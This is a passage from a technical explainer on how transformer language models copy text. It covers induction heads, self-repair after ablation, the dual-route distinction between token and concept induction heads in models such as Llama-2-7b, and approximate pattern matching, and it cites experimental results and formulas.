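The earlier component writes to the residual stream with the matrix *W*, the later one reads from it with the matrix *R*, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Wang linked the pairs of heads with unusually high scores and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities, which are groups with many links among their members. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contains the model's five strongest induction heads and the previous-token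 head most strongly connected to them.

To measure copying, Wang gives the model 128 random tokens twice and subtracts the average loss on the second copy from the average loss on the first. In GPT-2 small this copying gain is 12.4 nats. The table shows how much of the gain disappears when mean ablation removes the five heads with the highest induction scores, the rest of the community, or the whole community. The last column shows the median reduction from removing random groups with as many heads in each layer as the whole community.

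| Model | Community size | Five heads | Community without the five | Whole community | Random, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% |
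| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% |

The result is clearest in GPT-2 medium. Its top five heads account for less than 5% of the gain, while the community of 47 heads, about an eighth of the total, accounts for nearly all of it. Removing the community hardly changed the loss on the first copy (12.60 to 12.52 nats) but raised the loss on the second from 0.20 to 11.70, so the model had stopped copying rather than become worse at prediction in general. Some of the 47 heads do other jobs in the circuit, so not all of them are copying heads.

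The results for the other large models are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 large, the community is a quarter of all heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. This severe general damage left the model worse at predicting the second copy than the first, which is why the figure exceeds 100%. In Pythia 2.8B, the same-layer control had to include 222 of the community's heads, since the community takes up more than half of many layers. Removing a second control set of equal size, drawn only from outside the community, destroyed 2.9% of the copying. We can conclude almost nothing from GPT-Neo, because removing random heads stopped its copying too.

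The 3.6% for GPT-2 large also understates the importance of the five heads. Removing them raised the loss on the second copy from 0.24 to 0.59 nats, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token fell from 79% to 55%. Copying became noticeably worse, but the increase of 0.35 nats is a small part of a gain of about 12 nats.

The experiment doesn't measure whether any remaining head changed its output, so it cannot support Wang's description of GPT-2 medium and large as the extreme cases of compensation. In the three-head example, removing one head destroys only 0.6% of the gain, even without compensation. Duplicate heads and a saturated score could explain the GPT-2 results equally well.

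In GPT-2 small, removing the main previous-token head reduced the gain by 1.9%, and removing the community's 24 other non-induction heads reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the two separate effects. This would be expected if the heads can stand in for each other, as in the example of the two marks on "ax". The 13.5% is uncertain because removing one of the five random groups used as its control reduced the gain by 36.1%.

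For the five induction heads and those 25 heads, the sum is too large instead. Removing the five alone destroyed 60.8% and removing the 25 alone destroyed 72.9%, which adds up to 133.7%, but removing both groups together destroyed 94.7%. Components that work in series behave this way. If the 25 heads supply the marks that the five induction heads use, removing either group breaks the same chain, so the sum includes much of the same loss twice.

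### Compensation after a removal

Only components later in the model can compensate for a removed head, because they must read the residual stream after the head would have written to it. The best-known case is a circuit in GPT-2 small for prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". At the last position, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads then attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit.

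When the name movers are removed, the residual stream no longer carries a strong signal for "Mary", so the copy-suppression heads have less to match and subtract less from the logit of "Mary". Other heads also begin to add more to that logit. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced this circuit, called these heads backup name movers. Because of both changes, the logit falls by less than the name movers had been adding.

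Later studies found similar responses elsewhere. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that later attention layers contributed more after an earlier component was removed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024. They found neurons in late MLPs that normally counteract an earlier head, and do so less once that head is removed. They also attributed part of the repair to the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

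Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair into these parts. On prompts of the Mary and John kind, they measure how far the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one. They remove the heads that retrieve the right name and account for the result as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

*D* is what the removed heads had been adding directly to the logit difference, and *H* is how much the logit difference falls when they are removed. *R* is the suppression that copy-suppression heads stop applying. *B* is the net change in what all other heads and MLPs add, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation. Logits don't saturate, so any gap between *D* and *H* comes from changes in the rest of the model.

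In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest. In the Pythia models, the share of the loss that was repaired varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared removals that lowered the logit by 0.5 before any repair. Pythia 410M recovered the whole loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its starting point, while Pythia 12B recovered only about 0.12 logits, leaving a loss of 0.38.

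Much of the difference comes from how strongly each model normally suppresses the right name. The copy-suppression heads in Pythia 410M subtract 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final difference between the names, while those in Pythia 12B subtract only 0.2, so the larger model has less suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the smaller models need suppression because their middle layers favour the right name too strongly. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference does rise above its final value and then fall, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Suppression and this overshoot also tend to develop together in training, though that correlation doesn't establish the cause.

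These heads retrieve names, so the figures don't apply directly to induction heads on random tokens. But the figures are evidence against a general rule that larger models compensate more, which one might otherwise infer from the contrast between GPT-2 small and its larger versions.

### Whether backup heads switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components are already active before another component fails. On their account, some components continually counteract a signal in proportion to its strength. When an experimenter weakens the signal, these components counteract it less, which looks like compensation for the loss.

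A single removal can't distinguish a switch from a proportional response, so Ahmad and colleagues vary the signal in steps. They use four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judge whether factual statements are true, and pair each true statement with a false version. In each model they identify one or two neurons that carry about half of the judgement. They then set these neurons to various values along a scale λ, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between them. The contribution of a later component *r* to the judgement should follow a straight line:

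$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component subtracts 2 from the right judgement in normal operation and contributes nothing at λ = 0. Removing the signal therefore seems to add 2 units of help. A component that switched on would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between fairly well. In the GPT-2 small circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten heads tested followed the rule, and all seven pushed against the signal. This is good evidence against a switch for those seven heads, but it doesn't explain the other three. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in the larger models for their effect on words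 about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

The type of ablation also matters. If a neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to 2 gives λ = 0, but setting it to zero gives λ = −2, well past the false statement's value of λ = −1. Zero ablation can therefore cause a much larger response than setting the neuron to the midpoint, which only removes the signal.

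### Changes during training

All of these responses happen within a single run of a model whose weights are fixed. Retraining can shift work between heads in a different way. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* retrained models after adding or leaving out the training examples that most influenced one induction head. In Pythia 160M, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26 and it stopped showing the induction pattern. In Pythia 14M, no score changed by more than about 0.1.

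The researchers call this compensatory behaviour, but they present it as a preliminary observation and do not establish its cause. The scores measure attention, so they don't show that the stronger heads took over the copying. Xu found in three larger models that induction heads also appear and disappear during ordinary training, which may explain some of the change.

### Telling the causes apart

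Saturation is the easiest explanation to check, because it affects probability, loss and accuracy but not logits. If removing a head lowers the right token's logit by as much as the head added to it, no other part of the model has compensated, even if the probability barely changes.

Removing all the copying heads together tests whether they duplicate one another. The prediction fails if other copying heads had kept the answer certain, but survives if the certainty came from grammar or a familiar phrase. The test can't show that all the heads were active beforehand, because it also removes any head that would have started copying only after the first one was gone.

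The way an experimenter chooses the group of heads can also determine the result in advance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads, called lesions, whose removal makes a target outcome more than 50% likely. Of the 54 lesions in the study, 51 met that threshold. In the 50 lesions with more than one head, removing any single head alone was not enough to meet it. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads across all the lesions, leaving that head in place while removing the rest of its lesion undid the effect. But the search had already trimmed most lesions until it could drop no more heads without losing the effect, so, as the study acknowledges, nearly every head was bound to look necessary. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the heads work only together.

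To detect compensation, an experimenter can remove the head twice. The first time, all later components are held at the outputs they gave in the intact model, so the fall in the logit is the head's direct effect. The second time, they run freely. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses the relation that Rushing and Nanda proposed:

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}$$

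If a head adds 5 to a logit directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 2, later components have restored the other 3. This difference measures self-repair. If the head is a pure duplicate that writes directly to the logits, removing it lowers the logit by the full 5. The amount of self-repair for a head can change. For a name-mover head in GPT-2, it grew steadily and then changed abruptly during further training on the Mary and John task.

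An experimenter can also freeze only the suspected backup heads. Gupta and colleagues held the heads that responded most to the removal at their original outputs and let everything after them run. As a comparison, they did the same to heads that had responded little. They report that the backup responses protected the prediction at every model size they tested.

These designs suit induction heads, which write to the logits directly, but they understate the effect of previous-token heads, which work by changing where later heads attend. The ablations in which Olsson and colleagues froze the attention patterns have the same limitation. For a previous-token head, the change in the induction head's attention is a better measure.

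Another design divides the credit among heads whose effects don't add up. The experimenter removes the heads one at a time, records the loss from each removal, and averages each head's loss over all possible orders. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value, and Kadem and Zheng describe its use for dividing the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. Wang's figures for GPT-2 small show that it also works for heads. Removing the main previous-token head first eliminates 1.9% of the copying gain. Removing the 24 other heads first eliminates 13.5%, and then removing the main head eliminates another 59.4%, for a joint loss of 72.9%. The main head's average is about 31% and the average for the 24 heads as a block is about 42%, which together make up the joint loss.

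Most studies don't report the measurements needed to calculate these averages. Four heads form 16 possible groups, counting the empty one, and Xu's experiment on the 51-million-parameter model covers six of them, with no pairs or triples. Thirty heads form more than a billion groups, so an experimenter would have to sample orders at random. The averages also don't show whether a head was copying all along or began only after another head was removed, since both kinds can receive the same credit. An experimenter can tell them apart only by comparing their outputs before and after the removal.

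## Separate heads for copying tokens and copying words

A model can still copy after losing a whole group of copying heads if other heads produce the same output in a different way. Feucht and colleagues found this in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. These models have token induction heads, which copy the next token regardless of its meaning, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. Feucht and colleagues call this the dual-route model of induction.

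The name comes from psychology. A reader can sound out a word piece by piece or recognise it as a whole, and some brain injuries damage only one of these abilities. In 1966 Marshall and Newcombe described a patient who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could still reach a word's meaning but not its spelling or sound. The comparison suggested what to look for in language models, though it isn't evidence about them.

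Translation gives a more direct reason to expect a second kind of copying. In one of Feucht and colleagues' examples, the French for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English word takes two, "pot" and "atoes". The tokens don't correspond one to one, so a head that copies single tokens cannot produce the translation. The model needs to copy the meaning of the French word and then produce the English tokens for it.

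### Patching "waxwing"

Feucht and colleagues extended the denoising test described earlier to whole words to find both kinds of head. For example, the clean prompt might begin with random tokens ending in "bar", followed by "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w". The corrupted prompt replaces the whole first half, including "waxwing", with other random tokens. The patch inserts one head's clean output at the second "bar".

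The inserted output can change two predictions. At "bar", the model predicts the next token, "w", and a token induction head makes "w" more likely because it has attended to the earlier "w". At the next position, "w", the model predicts "ax". The patch doesn't alter that position directly, so it can help only if heads in later layers attend from "w" back to "bar" and read the patched head's output. That output would make "ax" more likely if the head had copied "waxwing" as a unit, but it would add nothing new if the head had copied only "w", which is already in the prompt.

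The two scores average these increases. For head *h* in layer *l*,

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big( P_{\text{patched}}(r_1) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r_1) \big)$$

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big( P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2) \big)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is a set of random token sequences, and $r_1$ is the first token of a sequence. $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of 1,024 words or names with several tokens each, and $c_2$ is the second token of a word or name, such as "ax" in "waxwing". If patching a head raises the probability of "ax" from 0.0002 to 0.0010, "waxwing" contributes a difference of 0.0008 to the average. The token score uses random sequences because either kind of head could raise the probability of the first token of a real word.

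A head might raise "ax" because it copies several tokens at once, whether or not they form a word. Feucht and colleagues checked this by also measuring the heads' effect on the second token of the random sequences. Some heads raised it, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

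The score can't distinguish a head that copies a whole word from one that copies only part of its meaning. A head that carried only the idea of a bird would also make "ax" more likely after "w", since few bird names begin that way. The concepts are also less varied than "waxwing" suggests. Many are names, because they are the subjects of factual statements, such as "Paul Chambers plays bass", from a dataset called CounterFact. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their earlier research suggested that models process names and ordinary multi-token words alike.

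### Why concept heads attend to the end of a word

The token "w" isn't enough to identify the word "waxwing", and the model has all three pieces only at "wing". Early layers combine the pieces there, a process researchers call detokenization. The combined meaning can differ greatly from that of the last piece alone, as with "cardinals", which splits into "card" and "inals".

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measured how much one early attention layer contributes to this. It artificially split words into two tokens, so that "poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". It then took layer 1's attention output at the shared last token from the run on one word and inserted it into the run on the other. This closed 50.8% of the gap between the two words' representations at layer 30. The same patch closed only 6.2% of the gap for pairs of ordinary words such as "the cat" and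 "a cat", so early attention did about eight times as much when the two tokens belonged to one word.

If a word's meaning is available at its last token, a head that copies meanings should attend there. Feucht and colleagues tested this with a last-token matching score. Their prompt has the random tokens and the word in its first half and only the random tokens in its second half, so it stops at the second "bar". The score is

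$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} A^{(l,h)}[x'_n,\, c_m]$$

where $A^{(l,h)}$ is the head's value-weighted attention, $x'_n$ is the second "bar" and $c_m$ is the last token of the word, here "wing". They compared it with a next-token matching score, which is prefix matching with value-weighted attention on random sequences.

In Llama-2-7b, the heads with the highest token copying scores mostly attend to the next token, and those with the highest concept copying scores mostly attend to the end of the next word. When the next word is "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Some concept heads also attend to "p", because the model may already be able to predict the word by that point.

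Across all the heads of Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlate with next-token matching at 0.63, and concept copying scores correlate with last-token matching at 0.44. The corresponding correlations are statistically significant in all four models. But in Llama-2-7b, attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying and 19% in concept copying (the squares of the correlations). Choosing concept heads by attention alone would therefore include many heads that have little effect and miss some that matter.

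### Little overlap between the two rankings

Few heads rank near the top for both kinds of copying. The two scores are negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Concept heads are concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers.

A few heads copy both tokens and words. In Llama-2-7b, head 11.2 (head 2 of layer 11) has the third-highest token copying score, but it also attends to "ane" when "windowpane" comes next. Head 13.23 is a concept head with a next-token matching score of about 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b have more shared heads near the top of the rankings than the two Llama models do.

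Heads can also change from one kind to the other during training. Feucht and colleagues scored saved versions of OLMo-2-7b and found that some of its strongest concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that concept heads can also develop when training rewards token copying much less. They trained two billion-parameter models from scratch. For one, they excluded from the loss every token that could be predicted by copying an earlier pair (31.7% of the training tokens). That model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, but the two models' concept copying scores looked similar. Concept heads therefore don't seem to depend on strong token copying, even if some heads in OLMo-2-7b passed through a stage of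 it. Şahin and colleagues scored the concept heads but didn't remove them, so the similar scores don't establish that both models rely on them equally.

### Small effects from one head, large effects from many

Feucht and colleagues patched about 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b together, which changed the word the model produced. The strongest of these heads, head 14.1, has a concept copying score of 0.0011, about ten times that of the next head. Patching it alone raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. An experimenter who looked only at single heads could reasonably conclude that nothing in this model copies words.

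The way logits become probabilities may explain part of this. Suppose that "ax" has a probability of 0.0001 in the corrupted run and that each of 20 concept heads adds 0.5 to its logit. Patching one head multiplies the odds of "ax" by 1.65, which raises its probability by only 0.000065. Twenty such increases add up to 0.0013. Patching all 20 heads together adds 10 to the logit and raises the probability to 0.69, an increase about 530 times as large as that sum.

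This is the reverse of the saturation described earlier, because the token is so unlikely that one head barely raises its probability. Measuring logits would again avoid much of the problem.

Such small scores also make the ranking less certain. Below head 14.1, scores differ by about 0.0001 or less, so exactly which heads are in a group of 32 or 80 matters less than what the group does as a whole.

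### Removing one group at a time

Feucht and colleagues tested the two groups of heads on lists of words. Each prompt lists ten words, then gives a matching list with the tenth entry missing. In one task, the first list contains French words such as "chiens", the second contains their English translations, and the model must supply the last translation. In other tasks, the model must supply synonyms, antonyms, capital letters, an exact copy of English words or an exact copy of random tokens. An answer counts as correct if its first token is right, and the translation tasks exclude word pairs that start with the same token.

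They then mean-ablated the top heads in one ranking at a time, at every prompt position, using 1,024 prompts per task. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Example | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | "any insp" to "any insp" | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | "coin" to "coin" | Little change | Little change |
| Changing capitals | "coin" to "COIN" | Little change | Little change |
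| Translating into English | "chiens" to "dogs" | Little change | Fails |
| Synonyms and antonyms | "messy" to "neat" | Little change | Fails |

The result for nonsense and translation is strong because it holds in both directions. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads harmed translation without harming nonsense copying, which suggests that it didn't simply damage the whole model. Removing token heads harmed nonsense copying more than translation, which argues against translation just being the harder task. The difference is partly one of degree, however. Feucht and colleagues describe nonsense copying as declining much faster than the other tasks as more token heads are removed.

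The experiment compares the two groups of heads with each other, not with random heads from the same layers. Since concept heads are concentrated in the early-middle layers, removing any large group of heads there might harm tasks that depend on meaning more than it harms exact copying. Removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers would test this.

The split is less clean in other models. In Llama-3-8b, changing capitalization seems to depend on both groups. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harms nonsense copying, which fits the larger overlap between its rankings of the two groups. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads damages translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two kinds of induction may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on 0.3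 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. This explanation is plausible, but the four models also differ in their data and design.

When Feucht and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b with words of fixed length, removing concept heads harmed translation less for single-token French words than for longer ones. In a single-token word, the next token is also the end of the word, so a token head that attends there can read the word's meaning as well as its spelling. The two groups of heads still had different effects on single-token words, but the difference was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

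### Why copying English words hides both groups

Llama-2-7b can still copy English words when either group of heads is removed, because it can copy "coin" as a token or as a meaning. This is the OR gate from the discussion of patching, except that each input is now a group of heads. An experimenter who tested the model only on familiar words would find that copying continued without the token heads and wrongly conclude that they weren't needed. The same test would lead to the same mistake about the concept heads. Each group is essential for something the other cannot do.

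As a test, ordinary text has the same weakness, because it consists mostly of words that the model knows. Random tokens are a better test of token heads, and translation is a better test of concept heads. Removing both groups together would test the explanation, which predicts that the model should then fail to copy English words. Feucht and colleagues report the effects of removing each group separately.

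How well English copying survives also depends on the prompt. In the main test, the model sees nine entries of the second list and only has to add the tenth. In a few further examples, the models had to write out a whole list of English words after 32 token heads had been removed. Llama-3-8b copied all ten words but left out their numbers. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used several of the words, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none. These single samples of generated text are too little to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that concept heads alone may not keep track of a long exact copy.

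### Paraphrasing without token heads

The clearest sign of the second route appears when a model copies a full sentence. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads, about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b, then gave the models a literary sentence twice and let them continue. The model produced a sentence with nearly the same meaning but different wording. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and it left out "not without pleasure".

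OLMo-2-7b also paraphrased, but it changed the meaning slightly by having the writer reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Pythia-6.9b changed the meaning much more, writing that the comments were "in general, true", which the original doesn't say. When only 16 heads were removed and it was given more of the opening, it copied the text almost exactly, moving only a phrase.

The effect also appeared in code. The models read a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-3-8b wrote the same operation in a single line with a different construction. It was the only one of the four models to produce a correct rewrite. Llama-2-7b used a similar construction, but its line performed a different operation.

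Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because that was enough to stop exact copying without stopping all copying, so the paraphrases depend on the number of heads removed. The paraphrases are also selected examples, not results from a scored test. Even so, general damage to the model would more likely produce errors unrelated to the original text than close restatements of it. The paraphrases would be expected if the model had lost much of its access to the exact tokens but still had access to the text's meaning.

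### Moving a word's meaning between languages

Removing concept heads shows that the model needs them to translate. To find out what these heads carry, Feucht and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another. The first prompt contains five Spanish words with their Italian translations, followed by "niño" ("child") as the word to translate. The second has the same format, but with Japanese-to-Chinese examples and a different final word. The researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads at the last position of the first prompt and inserted them at the last position of the second, repeating this for each new token the model generated.

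The model then outputs the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed which word the model produced but not the output language. If the heads had carried the Italian word, the patch should have pushed the model towards Italian. If they had carried only the instruction to translate, the model should have translated its own Japanese word. This result is better evidence for copied meaning than a small rise in the probability of "ax", because the model has to produce the particular word in a language that doesn't appear in the source prompt.

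Patching about 80 heads, or 8% of the total, had the strongest effect in Llama-2-7b. Removing about 80 concept heads produced the widest gap between translation and nonsense copying, so both experiments suggest a group of similar size. Feucht and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with other sets of languages, including a patch from Russian–Spanish into English–Japanese. The patch was least effective from French–English into German–Russian. For that set, patching function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate, changed the output language but not the word being translated.

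The experiment's scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was contained in one. And because 80 heads were patched together, the experiment can't show that each of them carries word meanings. Some may contribute nothing, and a few strong heads, such as 14.1, may produce much of the effect.

### Concept and token subspaces

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the heads' output-value weights to separate a word's meaning from its spelling. They added together the weights of the top *k* concept heads in Llama-2-7b to make a single matrix, which they call a concept lens:

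$$L_{C_k} = \sum_{(l,h) \in C_k} W_O^{(l,h)}\, W_V^{(l,h)}$$

$C_k$ is the set of the top *k* concept heads, and *k* is 80, the number that worked best in the language experiment. Multiplying a vector from the residual stream by this matrix approximates what these heads would together extract from it. The result is exact only if the heads are all in the same layer. A token lens is built in the same way from the top token heads.

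One test of the lenses used analogies. If word vectors capture meaning in a regular way, Athens − Greece + China should give a vector close to Beijing. Each word was placed after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", and the lens was applied to the residual stream at the word's last token. An analogy counted as correct if, of all the words in the task, the right answer was nearest to the result. The concept lens was 80% accurate, compared with 47% for the original vectors. On capital cities, it did as well as the model itself when given five examples.

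The token lens worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling. Plural verbs worked only with the token lens, and Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because a verb's ending mostly marks agreement. They also tried a lens made from every head in the model. It did worse than the better of the two selective lenses on all 14 main tasks except those for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, so the improvement doesn't come merely from passing the vectors through attention weights.

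This cannot work for some relations, such as opposites, because possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible, which is true only if both words have the same vector. Other failures are harder to explain. On some tasks that seem simple, the nearest word was often one of the three already in the sum.

The word "subspace" can mislead here, because a lens made from 80 heads changes how much each direction of the residual stream counts instead of discarding most of them. Llama-2-7b's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and each head can write to at most 128 of them, so 80 heads could cover them all. Feucht and colleagues found that the lenses do. But when they kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, accuracy on the tasks they checked didn't fall, so most of the useful information fits into about a sixteenth of the dimensions.

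When the lens is applied at "inals", the last token of "cardinals", it also brings out words related to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the context. This supports the claim that the last token holds the meaning of the whole word and that concept heads can extract it. However, the analogies don't involve copying and come from one model, so they show what the heads' weights pick out rather than what the heads do in a given prompt.

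### Evidence from other tasks and models

The patching and ablations above cover four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Research on other tasks supports a distinction between copying tokens and copying meanings, though most of it doesn't test the same heads.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) separated copying a name's tokens from recovering its meaning by blocking attention instead of removing heads. It blocked only the attention from surrounding tokens to the name. The model often could no longer copy the name's exact tokens, but it could still recover what the name referred to. Exact copying became possible when the surrounding tokens could attend to the name in just one or two layers. Unlike recovering the meaning, exact copying therefore required information stored outside the name.

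*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested whether heads that respond to repetition help build representations of concepts. It removed these heads and measured how consistently 73 later concept heads represented the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The model then answered fewer questions correctly, but its concept heads were no less consistent. Removing random heads did make them less consistent. The comparison with random heads is useful because Feucht and colleagues' experiments lack one, but heads chosen for their response to repetition may not be the same as token induction heads.

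The closest independent follow-up concerns pronouns. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, gave models short texts in which, for example, a technician is "they" and a customer mentioned later is "she". The model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the pronoun that belongs to the technician ("they"), repeat the most recent pronoun ("she"), or fall back on the stereotype that technicians are men ("he").

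Trinley and colleagues searched the residual stream of six models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, for directions that changed the answer when swapped between prompts. The directions for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype behaved alike, while those for the most recent pronoun behaved differently. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the most recent pronoun produced the expected answer in 99% of cases on the texts designed to isolate the use of that pronoun, but in only 12% and 0% of cases on the other two sets.

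Their analysis of attention heads found a similar division. Retrieving the technician's pronoun and using the stereotype share a small, localized route that copies the occupation and its pronoun as a unit. Repeating the last pronoun depends on a more widely spread route that copies tokens. This extends the distinction to new models and a new task. But "he", "she" and "they" are single tokens, so the unit here is a link between two words, not the meaning of one word with several tokens.

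Translation research gives more indirect support. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that determine the output language and heads that preserve the meaning of a sentence. In Gemma-3-12B, only 13% of the heads in the top 5% for either job were in the top 5% for both. When they removed the meaning heads and asked for translations from English, the model often repeated the English source, which suggests that exact copying survived.

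Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts, so their experiments don't replicate the transfer of "child" into Chinese. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one sentence and leaves what the prompts share, which is the task of preserving meaning. Consistent with this, the averages for different language pairs were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.7 and 0.9.

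Heads that matter for translation may also have broader uses. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) removed the ten heads that most favoured correct translations and found that models also became worse at judging whether sentences were acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions in a single language. A fall in translation accuracy after a head is removed is therefore weak evidence that the head is specialised for translation. In the dual-route model, concept heads also handle synonyms and antonyms, so the theory doesn't depend on such specialisation. It does require exact copying to keep working when the concept heads are removed, and among the four original models that result is clearest in Llama-2-7b.

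## Copying from approximate and abstract matches

The rule for exact copying doesn't cover Llama-2-7b translating "chiens" as "dogs", because "dogs" isn't in the prompt. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed a looser rule that might cover it. If A\* B\* occurs early in a prompt and a similar A occurs later, the model continues with a B that resembles B\*. They called this "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" pattern completion.

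The word "fuzzy" runs together three cases:

- Soft matching: the head finds something similar to the current token and copies what followed it exactly. After "The physician sighed. The doctor", it raises the logit of "sighed".
- Changed output: the match is exact, but the head raises a different form of the token it attends to. After "The red car stopped. All the red", it raises "cars".
- Role matching: the earlier text has the same pattern as the current text but none of its words. After "cup lid cup, fox pen fox, sun map", the model continues with "sun".

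The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found fit the second case, since later layers can express a copied meaning in another language. Role matching is the furthest from ordinary induction. A head that attended to the last word of an earlier group and copied it would wrongly produce "cup" or "fox".

All three could come from the two-head circuit found in small models, working on vectors that carry more information, or from different mechanisms that happen to fit the same formula. The two explanations differ in which abilities an experimenter should expect to break by disabling a given head.

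### How a query and a key can match approximately

The induction circuit doesn't require the tokens it matches to be identical. The head compares a query with a key by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results, and this sum rises smoothly as the two vectors become more alike. In the example above, a previous-token head marks "sighed" as preceded by "physician". If the model represents "physician" and "doctor" by similar vectors, the key at "sighed" will match the query from "doctor" almost as well as it would match one from a second "physician".

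Softmax then converts the match scores $s_j$ into attention weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose that the token after an earlier "doctor" scores 10, the token after "physician" scores 7, and 100 unrelated positions score 0 each.

| Earlier text contains | Attention to the token after "doctor" | Attention to the token after "physician" | All other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
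| Both words | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Only "doctor" | 99.5% | | 0.5% |
| Only "physician" | | 91.6% | 8.4% |

When both are present, the synonym gets a twentieth of the attention that the exact repeat gets, but it gets over 90% of the total when there is no exact repeat. The prefix-matching test can therefore miss soft matching, because every token in it has an exact repeat and a head that also matches synonyms can score as high as one that doesn't. A better test would replace the earlier "doctor" with "physician" in some prompts and with an unrelated word in others, then compare the attention to the token that follows the replaced word.

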